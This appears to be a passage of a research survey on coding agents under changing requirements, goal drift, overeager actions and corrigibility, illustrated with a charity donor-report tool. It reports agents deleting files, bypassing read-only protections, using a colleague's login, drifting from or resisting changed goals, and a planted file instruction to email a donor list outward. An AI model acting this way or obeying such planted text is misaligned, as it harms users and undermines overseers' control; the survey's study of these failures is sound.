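The failure reports came from the same tests that decided the final score. Few requesters could give such accurate feedback. But the reports can explain only the second rise in FeatureLoop, from 51.6% to 64.1%, because agents given staged requests without reports had already scored higher than those given a full request.

The failure reports, and the extra attempts that came with them, probably account for most of the second rise. With reports available, 369 of the 732 runs succeeded without needing one, close to the 378 that succeeded in the staged version without reports, and another 100 succeeded after at least one report. Results on individual jobs are less informative. In 119 cases, a model failed a job without reports and succeeded when they were available, but in 57 of these the successful run never received a report, so the change must have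 come from chance differences between runs.

Feng and colleagues counted 733 stages that failed after the agent's first response. Even with accurate reports, agents fully repaired only 15.4% of them within two revisions, and the second revision added just 18 of the 113 repairs. Each report covered at most two problems, so an agent might not learn of every problem. The overall rate also depends heavily on nine TypeScript jobs, most of them long, which produced 354 of the failed stages. In a long job, one fault that the agent never fixes makes every later stage fail too. Outside those nine jobs, agents repaired 26% of failed stages.

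Later work also broke features that had been working. Of 642 requirements that passed their tests and were retested at a later stage, 11.4% then failed. GPT-6 Astra lost none of its 57, while Grok 4.6 lost 13 of 46. In one job, Grok fixed the first stage of a chat program, introduced an error during the second, and kept adding features through four more stages without removing the error. The charity's agent should therefore rerun the test for the anonymity rule after every change, even one that seems to affect only the layout.

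In 75.3% of the failed runs, the agent either skipped a relevant check of what the user would do or tested a substitute. For example, one agent tested an internal function while the live program still used the old code. For the charity, the agent should produce a real donor report and check the total printed on it, even if the function that adds up gifts passes its test.

### Vague openings and lost details

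SWE-INTERACT's simulated user was deliberately terse, but this explains only a small part of the fall in success. Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a neutral user who gave more information at once. In one example, this user put a long specification in the opening message, asked for one small change to the plan and approved the first version. GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 each solved 29.3% of the tasks with the neutral user, versus 25.3% and 22.7% respectively in comparable runs with the terse user. With the original instructions, both models solved roughly 50%.

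The simulated user may have left out some details when passing on the instructions. The tests often depended on exact names and formats, which the original instructions included. In one task, the tests called a function with one argument, but the user had described only a version that needed two. When another model classified the causes of failure, about 12% of its labels were for requirements the user had never mentioned. If 12% of the failed runs would otherwise have passed, the best models' success rate would rise from about 25% to 34%. One run could have several labels, so the share of affected runs may be higher.

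FeatureLoop was less likely to have this problem. Human reviewers checked each stage's messages and tests before the experiment, so its staged requests were more likely to contain the same information as the full request.

Lost details are only part of the explanation in SWE-INTERACT. About a third of the labels were for requirements the user had mentioned but the agent never implemented. Another third were for technical mistakes in implementing requirements the agent had understood.

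The best agent may also depend on how the requester works. In SWE-WhatIf, Kim and colleagues ranked five models on 58 replayed sessions. GPT-6 Sol came first when the opening request was detailed, and Claude Opus 5.5 came first when it was brief. Each model tried each task only once, so this difference needs confirmation.

### Adding to finished work or replacing guesses

FeatureLoop's requester only adds requirements, so the agent never has to find and remove a stale one. Many jobs were also easy to divide. Thirty-three of the 61 had only two stages, and 32 of the 147 later requirements had little in common with the previous request beyond belonging to the same program. One job combined a check on web server modules with a function for formatting durations. Unsurprisingly, an agent does better when it can handle two such features separately.

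Staging may help less with longer jobs, but the evidence is mixed. In the nine TypeScript jobs, six of which had at least five stages, the success rate was 12.0% with a full request and 10.2% with staged requests. Command-line programs averaged 4.1 stages, and their success rate still rose by about seven points with staging.

In SWE-INTERACT, the agent built a version of the whole product from a vague outline. The user's corrections then often required it to replace parts it had guessed wrong, even if the user never withdrew a requirement.

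Agents that asked questions while coding in SWE-Clar may have had the same problem. Li and colleagues tentatively suggest that the agents confused earlier assumptions with current requirements. When tested separately on the requirements, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 59.0% after asking during the work and 71.8% after asking beforehand. But agents that start coding early may also ask fewer questions, and the comparison doesn't include how many they asked. The difference in finished work is clearer. There were 30 jobs that Luna completed only when it asked first, and seven that it completed only when it could ask during the work.

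### Agents that stop too early

In FeatureLoop, the requester sends every stage even if earlier ones have failed, but in SWE-INTERACT the agent decides when to submit and can miss later requirements. Kimi K2.6 usually submitted after the user's first correction, before receiving the remaining requirements. This may explain much of Kimi's fall from 25.3% to 14.7%, but GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 usually continued for much longer and lost more points.

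Agents in SWE-Clar often stopped asking questions too soon. When they stopped, the client had fully disclosed, on average, only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. (These averages exclude unusually short and long conversations.) Stopping early probably explains much of the gap between asking first and starting with complete requirements. If the charity's agent said it had no more questions, the manager should still check its list of requirements for anything missing before it started work.

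The experiments suggest that working in steps helps when the requester states each requirement clearly and the agent can add it to finished work. Working in steps is more likely to do harm when the agent has to draw the requirements out of the requester or has already built on guesses. None of the experiments varied these conditions separately. Feng's group could test this explanation by starting some FeatureLoop jobs with a vague outline of the final product and keeping the later messages the same.

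### When real clients disclose requirements

Li and colleagues also studied the original conversations between Upwork clients and freelancers. They measured when requirements missing from the initial request first appeared. On average, 69.2% of these requirements appeared in the first quarter of the time between the first and last messages.

This supports asking questions early, but it doesn't show that clients could have answered them all before work began. The researchers did not know when coding started, and a quarter of a four-month project is a month, so some clients may already have seen a draft by then. The analysis used only the final version of any requirement that changed, so it can't show how often clients changed their minds. The researchers also left out jobs that depended heavily on design, where a draft is especially likely to prompt new requirements.

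Nearly a third of the later requirements still appeared after the first quarter. An agent that ended all contact before coding could miss them. It could avoid this by asking the known questions first and then returning with a draft, but SWE-Clar did not test that combination.

### How well simulated users stand in for people

Raghavendra's group modelled their simulated user on the most common kind of developer in SWE-chat, who writes short messages and objects to details. The results depended on which model played this user. With Opus 4.7 as the user, GPT 5.5 solved 25.3% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 22.7%. With GPT 5.5 as the user, the conversations were much longer, and GPT 5.5 solved 24.0% while Opus 4.8 solved 30.7%. With only 75 tasks, the change in ranking could be due to chance, but one simulated user is still a weak basis for ranking the agents.

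*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) based each simulated user on one real coding session. The simulator had a record of what the real user wanted and the conditions under which that person had stepped in. Four annotators compared simulated sessions with real ones and tried to identify the real user. They mistook the simulation for the real user in 46% of 312 judgments, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

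A simulation can sound like a person without doing what that particular person would do. When Kim and colleagues rated how closely simulated replies matched real ones, SWE-Together's simulator scored 51.3 out of 100 and SWE-INTERACT's scored 35.0, against 53.2 for SWE-WhatIf's. The researchers also looked for four kinds of error in the replayed sessions. The table gives the share of replays in which each simulated user made the error at least once:

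| Error by the simulated user | SWE-INTERACT | SWE-Together | SWE-WhatIf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for something before the real user did | 53.4% | 12.9% | 33.1% |
| Asks for work the real user never requested | 70.2% | 44.9% | 52.2% |
| Lets the agent continue where the real user stepped in | 3.4% | 96.1% | 5.6% |
| Leaves out a request that still applies | 23.6% | 35.4% | 21.3% |

A user who adds unnecessary work gives the agent more chances to break something, which could exaggerate the harm from gradual requests, while a passive user could hide that harm by failing to object. These comparisons come from the group that built SWE-WhatIf, and a language model classified the errors. SWE-INTERACT's user was also designed for different tasks.

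A more serious doubt is whether SWE-INTERACT's user rewards the right behaviour. Kim's group used it to compare agents told to avoid what the real user had objected to with agents told to repeat it. The agents told to avoid it won 50.6% of the comparisons, counting ties as half a win, which is no better than chance.

SWE-Clar's simulated client may be more reliable than a real one. A second model checked its replies before the coding agent saw them and requested revisions for 561 of 4,418 questions. The first draft was wrong in about 54% of those cases. A real client's answers aren't checked this way, and people in the shopping studies gave wrong answers up to 17% of the time.

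Sixteen developers reviewed simulations based on their own sessions and judged that 49% of the replies sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not. Simulated users are therefore useful for controlling which facts an agent receives and when. They are less reliable for estimating how often a real requester would object or give up, which affects how well step-by-step work turns out.

### The final target is fixed in advance

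The simulated user's requirements in SWE-INTERACT come from a task description that the researchers wrote into the user's instructions beforehand. The conversations can look as though the user discovers requirements by seeing the work, because the instructions also tell the user to notice problems in the implementation and raise them one at a time. SWE-Clar's client also has the complete requirements from the start, and FeatureLoop's stages follow a fixed sequence.

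Feng's group classified 85 of the 147 later requirements in FeatureLoop as new directions or as dependent on information that the agent could not have had earlier. Even these 85 were late-disclosed, because the researchers, unlike the agent, already knew what the requester would ask for.

SWE-Together and SWE-WhatIf start from real sessions, but their replays are limited to what the original users asked for. SWE-Together also used only 109 of 11,260 sessions, favouring those with clear goals and checkable results. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out much ambiguous and open-ended work.

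These experiments use a fixed target, which favors full specification, and a real requester may not have one. They help estimate how much it helps to state something like the charity's anonymity rule at the start. But an agent that perfectly followed the manager's first specification would still have listed the gifts by date, and she would have rejected the reports. The scores also leave out the time it takes to write a complete specification, which is a real burden for teams that use spec-driven development.

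A better test would use requesters with real tasks of their own. Researchers could randomly assign half of them to answer an agent's questions and approve a full specification, and the other half to start with a short request and review drafts. Both groups would have equal time. After using the result for a week, each requester would judge how well it met their needs. In the 1982 experiment with student teams, by contrast, course leaders judged the programs but had not been waiting to use them.

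## Telling a legitimate change from goal drift and scope creep

A difference between the finished donor tool and the manager's first request doesn't by itself show whether anything went wrong. She may have asked for the change, the job may have been impossible without it, or the agent may have invented it. The experiments on changing requests tested whether agents follow changes that a user really made. An agent also has to avoid acting on changes that nobody with authority has made, including its own.

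### Five questions about a change

These questions separate most cases:

- Who proposed the change?
- Does that source have authority over the task?
- Does the existing request already imply the change?
- Did the agent disclose it, and did someone with authority approve it?
- Can the agent undo it?

Here they are applied to four events at the charity:

| Event | Source and authority | Already implied? | Disclosed and approved? | Easy to undo? | What the agent should do |
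|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager moves the reporting year. | The manager, who has authority | No | She asked for it | Yes, until the reports go out | Apply it |
| The agent reads a second yearly sheet and rewrites the December test. | The agent, which has none | Yes, by the new year | Needs disclosure only | Yes | Go ahead and list it |
| The agent merges rows in the charity's own spreadsheet that seem to belong to the same donor. | The agent, which has none | No | No | Only with a backup | Leave the original alone and propose the merge |
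| A project file tells "any reporting tool" to email the full donor list to an outside address. | An unknown writer, with no known authority | No | No | No | Refuse, and tell the manager |

The first change is legitimate because the manager has the authority to make it, even though April to March contradicts her original request. The second was the agent's idea, but it is legitimate because correct reports are impossible without it. The other two need her approval. Being able to undo a change reduces the harm a mistake would do, but it doesn't make the change authorised.

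The agent opened the project file to learn what the gifts to the school library had paid for. It can use facts from the file, such as the number of classrooms that got books, without following instructions in it. The instruction in this file could be a prompt injection, which is what security researchers call text planted to redirect an AI system. It might also be genuine, perhaps a note from the treasurer. The agent can't tell, and asking the manager would do far less harm than leaking the list.

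She can also give a document some of her authority. If she tells the agent to follow the charity's style guide, the agent can follow it on the typeface, but not on who receives the donor list.

The five questions are better at catching goal drift than scope creep. Suppose the manager asks for a logo, then a chart, then a Welsh version. She has the authority to make each request, but the job may double in size without her deciding that it should. A limit on the total cost of changes, like the one in the Arkansas mail contract, would prompt her to decide whether she wants the larger job.

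### Pressure to abandon a goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, ran the first stress test of goal drift. An agent managed a simulated investment fund with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The available shares forced a choice between the two. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent read news of competitors' success and emails from unhappy stakeholders, all favouring the other goal. None directly told it to change its goal.

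The researchers compared each run with one that had no such pressure:

drift = share of the budget invested in line with the goal without pressure − the same share under pressure

If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the drift score was 0.2. A rise counted as zero.

When the instructions only stated the goal, the four agents' scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Telling the agents that this was their only goal and that they should ignore the other one completely reduced drift significantly in every case. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens.

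Some of the drift under the shorter instructions may have been a reasonable reading of them. A human fund manager whose stakeholders kept complaining would probably take some notice, since "maximise profits" doesn't obviously mean "ignore everyone else". The best response might have been to report the complaints to whoever set the goal, but the score wouldn't reflect that because it counts only investments.

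In another version, the agent had to pursue a temporary goal first, such as making money until the fund reached a certain size, and then return to its main goal. Agents drifted more after longer temporary phases. Arike and colleagues also counted it as drift through inaction when the agent failed to sell shares it had bought for the temporary goal. These shares resemble work left over from a requirement that no longer applies.

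### Drift taken over from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the same kind of pressure, the newer models all kept to the profit goal with at most minor fluctuations. Only GPT-4o mini, an older model included for comparison, drifted.

The researchers then gave each newer model the record of a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had it continue the run for ten more quarters. The instructions still gave the original goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal.

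All the models inherited the same drifting run, so another history might have produced a different ranking. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the result shows that a model can resist outside pressure and still copy bad decisions it finds in its own context.

In a version with a 32-quarter temporary goal, most models that took over knew the goal and put new money into the right shares, but kept the wrong shares they had inherited. Menon and colleagues counted this as drift because the instructions explicitly told the models to use the whole budget. Unclear instructions can also cause drift. In a separate test without a temporary goal, GPT-5 mini drifted more when the instructions didn't make clear that the budget included existing shares.

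Drift scores measure how closely an agent follows its assigned goal, whether or not the goal is a good one. In a second simulation, the agent had to put insured patients first in an emergency room queue, and putting sicker patients ahead of them counted as drift.

Inherited drift could occur at the charity if its agent started adding appeals for money to the donor reports and the manager then gave the unfinished job to a better model. The new agent might see the appeals in hundreds of drafts and keep writing them. The manager should give it the approved specification along with the files, and it should check the existing drafts against that specification before writing more. Menon and colleagues didn't test such a check.

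### Unrequested actions on ordinary tasks

An agent can keep its goal and still do things nobody asked for. This accounted for about a tenth of the breakdowns in the session logs. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls an action overeager if the request doesn't authorise it, explicitly or by implication, and it either changes something or reads sensitive data. In one of the paper's 500 tasks, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some production passwords. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

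The researchers first had to deal with a problem in their own test. Some versions of a task had a block of text stating what the user permitted, and an agent could follow this text without working out the limits for itself. They therefore ran 76 tasks in Claude Code with and without it:

| Model | Overeager runs with the permission text | Overeager runs without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
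| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The permission text makes a test less informative, but it suggests that a requester may prevent a lot of trouble by writing down a few limits. The size of the benefit is uncertain. The researchers chose these 76 tasks by hand, and when they also varied four other features of the tasks, the gap for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6. Repeating the MiniMax test without the text, using a different random seed, gave 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

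The product around the model made a larger difference. Across all tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex CLI and 1.1% in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute the low rate in OpenHands to the fact that it asks before continuing. They ran the tests with permission checks turned off, so people who leave approvals on should see fewer of these actions. The automatic scoring was also too strict, since a human check of 50 runs found that about a quarter of the flagged ones were acceptable.

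*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, found overeager actions in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. This doesn't estimate how often they happen in ordinary work, because the method deliberately favoured the situations most likely to trigger them and added text that nudged the agent towards them. The product again explained more of the variation than the model did (56% against 21%), but this time the highest rate, 57.2%, came from OpenHands running GLM-5. In both studies, the product mattered, but the results don't show which product is safest, so a requester should test the combination of product and model she plans to use.

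### Audits that continue real sessions

Agents may behave better if they realise that they are being tested. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tries to keep them from realising this by starting from real SWE-chat sessions, each cut off partway through. A language model called the auditor then plays the user and supplies the results of the agent's commands, while the model under test plays the agent. A judge, also a language model, scores only what happens after the cut.

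To check realism, the judge compared transcripts with 30 other real sessions and chose the more realistic of each pair. It preferred the audits 42% of the time and the real sessions they were based on 43% of the time. It preferred audits that the auditor invented from scratch only 29% of the time. The comparison used just ten source sessions, but the difference is large. In the full set of 900 audits, no model stated that it was in a test, and five expressed some suspicion.

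Lim and Neo tried three situations with Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table gives the range across the three models:

| Situation | Overeager action | Share of audits |
|---|---|---|
| The user only asks questions, such as "why is this slow?" | Editing files | 6–31% |
| The agent's login fails, and a colleague's login is in a nearby file. | Using the colleague's login | 1–6% |
| The user asks for a change to a file that turns out to be read-only. | Getting around the protection | 87–94% |

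The user had asked for a change to the protected file, so an agent could easily mistake the protection for a fault, which makes the file result less alarming. The researchers repeated the audits with a written project rule against editing or unlocking read-only files. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped trying to get around the protection in any audit, while Kimi K3 still tried in 13 of 100. In one of these, it acknowledged the rule and concluded, "I need to work around it." The user's request and the project's rule conflicted, so the agent should have asked which one applied.

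The 31% for editing in response to questions, also from Kimi K3, needs some caution. A human annotator checked ten such audits and disagreed with the judge in three because the agent had changed only comments or documents. Still, a manager who asks "why do the reports use the calendar year?" may want only an answer.

A user's authority over a task doesn't cover everything an agent might use to complete it. In one audit, the user could ask DeepSeek to publish code, but couldn't authorize it to act as a colleague. DeepSeek used the colleague's account anyway. When the user objected and asked whether it could withdraw what it had published, DeepSeek used the account again to withdraw it.

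### When an expansion counts as approved

The judge's instructions in these audits give the most detailed rules on approval of any of these studies. They start from the "effective mandate", which is what a reasonable user would think they had authorised, given the request, its limits, any broad permission and earlier approvals. The judge then checks whether the action was necessary, whether it would surprise the user and whether it broke a stated limit.

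An agent that proposes expanding the task and waits for an answer has not overreached. If the user says "yes, go ahead", the mandate is wider from then on. Telling the user afterwards doesn't count as approval. It makes the overreach less serious if the action is reversible and the agent explains how to reverse it, but it doesn't reduce the score for the harm done. A broad instruction such as "clean it up while you're in there" can cover tidying the file the agent is working on, but never a destructive or external action that the user didn't name.

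Suppose the charity's agent wants to merge the duplicate donors. If it shows the manager the list and she agrees, the merge is authorised. If it merges them in its own copy and tells her, it has gone a little too far, but she can easily undo it. Merging them in the charity's original without telling her is much worse, even if every merge is correct, because the judge ignores whether unauthorised work turned out well. She might be glad of the result, but she had no chance to say that two of the donors were a father and son with the same name.

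Most audits involved little or no overreach under these rules. The three models' average scores were between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 (no overreach) to 10. However, the "reasonable user" standard leaves much to the judge's discretion, and real users differ in how much initiative they like.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by source: OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's. Web pages, files and other tool outputs have no authority unless OpenAI, the developer or the user grants it. A later message replaces an earlier one at the same level if the two conflict or the later one makes the earlier one irrelevant. When it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the model should assume that the earlier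 context still matters, if that is plausible.

For longer jobs, the model and the user should agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers the goals the model may pursue, the costs and side effects it may cause, and when it must stop to ask. Only the original user or developer can approve a wider scope, even if going beyond it would clearly help the user. Any agents the model brings in must respect the same scope and any later changes to it. OpenAI also warns against scopes so narrow that people get used to approving everything.

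A model should not follow every instruction in a document just because the user told it to follow the document. In one example, a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company's internal wiki, and one of them is to switch off two-factor authentication. The model should question that instruction before acting, because someone may have tampered with the page.

OpenAI replaced this version in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version updates the ranking of instructions and includes a section on using conversations and memories to understand what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI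 Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out what Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and generally favors good judgment over strict rules. It says Claude should interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. Claude can object to how a user wants something done, but should then respect the user's decision.

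Both companies would want the charity's agent to mention the duplicate donors and leave the spreadsheet alone. They differ more on small, helpful extras. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, an agent must ask before going beyond the agreed scope, which makes violations easy to spot. Anthropic's approach leaves more room for sensible exceptions but may make the agent harder for the manager to predict. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage.

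These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always behave that way. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

### Firm goals and proper corrections

An agent that resists unhappy stakeholders, planted text and another agent's bad habits might also resist its requester. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets the right people correct it or shut it down. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that hold their goals more firmly may be less corrigible. They also point out that drift currently limits the danger from a deceptive agent, since the agent can't stick to a harmful plan for long.

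One answer is that the agent should be firm about who may change the task but flexible about the task itself. An agent whose goal is to "produce calendar-year reports" would treat the manager's change as an obstacle, so its goal should instead be to "produce what the manager currently requires", which includes the change. OpenAI's 2025 rules take this approach by allowing a model to pursue only goals that follow from the instructions in force.

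Menon and colleagues ran a test that bears on this. A model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers rewrote its original instructions to make lower emissions the goal. They sent no message about the change, so the model saw new instructions above a long record of its own work towards the old goal. This table sets the results beside those of the test with an inherited history:

| Model | After taking over from a drifting agent | After its own goal changed |
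|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini | Returned to the assigned goal | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Saw the goal but pursued it poorly | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | Saw the goal but pursued it poorly | Usually switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | Adopted the drift | Switched |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopted the drift | Kept the old goal |

The GPT models resisted drift and also did well in the last column, so resisting drift doesn't always make a model harder to correct. Qwen failed both tests, perhaps because in each it followed the record of past actions instead of its current instructions. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept the old goal. These were small tests in a trading game, and the models had no obvious reason to care which goal they pursued, so the results provide little evidence about an agent that deliberately resists correction.

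An agent that is firm about authority can still go wrong if it misjudges who has it. In another test, the system instructions gave one goal and a user message gave the opposite one. The GPT models always followed the system instructions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever did. Neither choice is always right. If a software company writes system instructions to limit what its customers can do, a customer shouldn't be able to override them. But if the charity's manager put her first specification in the system instructions herself and later changed the reporting year in the chat, an agent that always ranks system instructions above user messages might keep using the calendar year. She can prevent this by updating the specification, or by writing in it that her later messages may change it.

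Anthropic gives oversight a higher priority than the agent's other aims. Askell and colleagues want Claude not to undermine people with a proper role in checking AI systems, for example when they tell it to stop, even if Claude is confident they are mistaken. Claude can still disagree openly. An agent also needs less proof of authority to stop than to start something new. If the charity's treasurer wrongly tells the agent to stop, the manager loses a little time, whereas wrongly sending out the donor list could do lasting damage. A sudden stop can leave work half done, which is one reason OpenAI's 2025 rules recommend making backups before irreversible steps.

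A reader's comment on *Claude's new constitution* objects to giving an AI complicated goals. It argues that if an AI with simple goals refuses to cooperate, its developers know something is wrong, but an AI with complicated values might be refusing on principle. Anthropic's decision to prioritize oversight partly answers this objection, because secretly working around an order to stop would be a clear warning sign whatever the AI's values. An open refusal to do new work is harder to interpret.

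The charity's manager could face a small version of this problem if several donors gave up their anonymity and the agent refused her request to name them in the trustees' list. The agent may still be following her original anonymity rule, g5, so it should tell her which requirement led it to refuse. She can then amend g5 and ask again. If the agent still refuses, the specification is no longer the reason, and she should find out whether the agent's developer has a rule against the request or the agent is malfunctioning.
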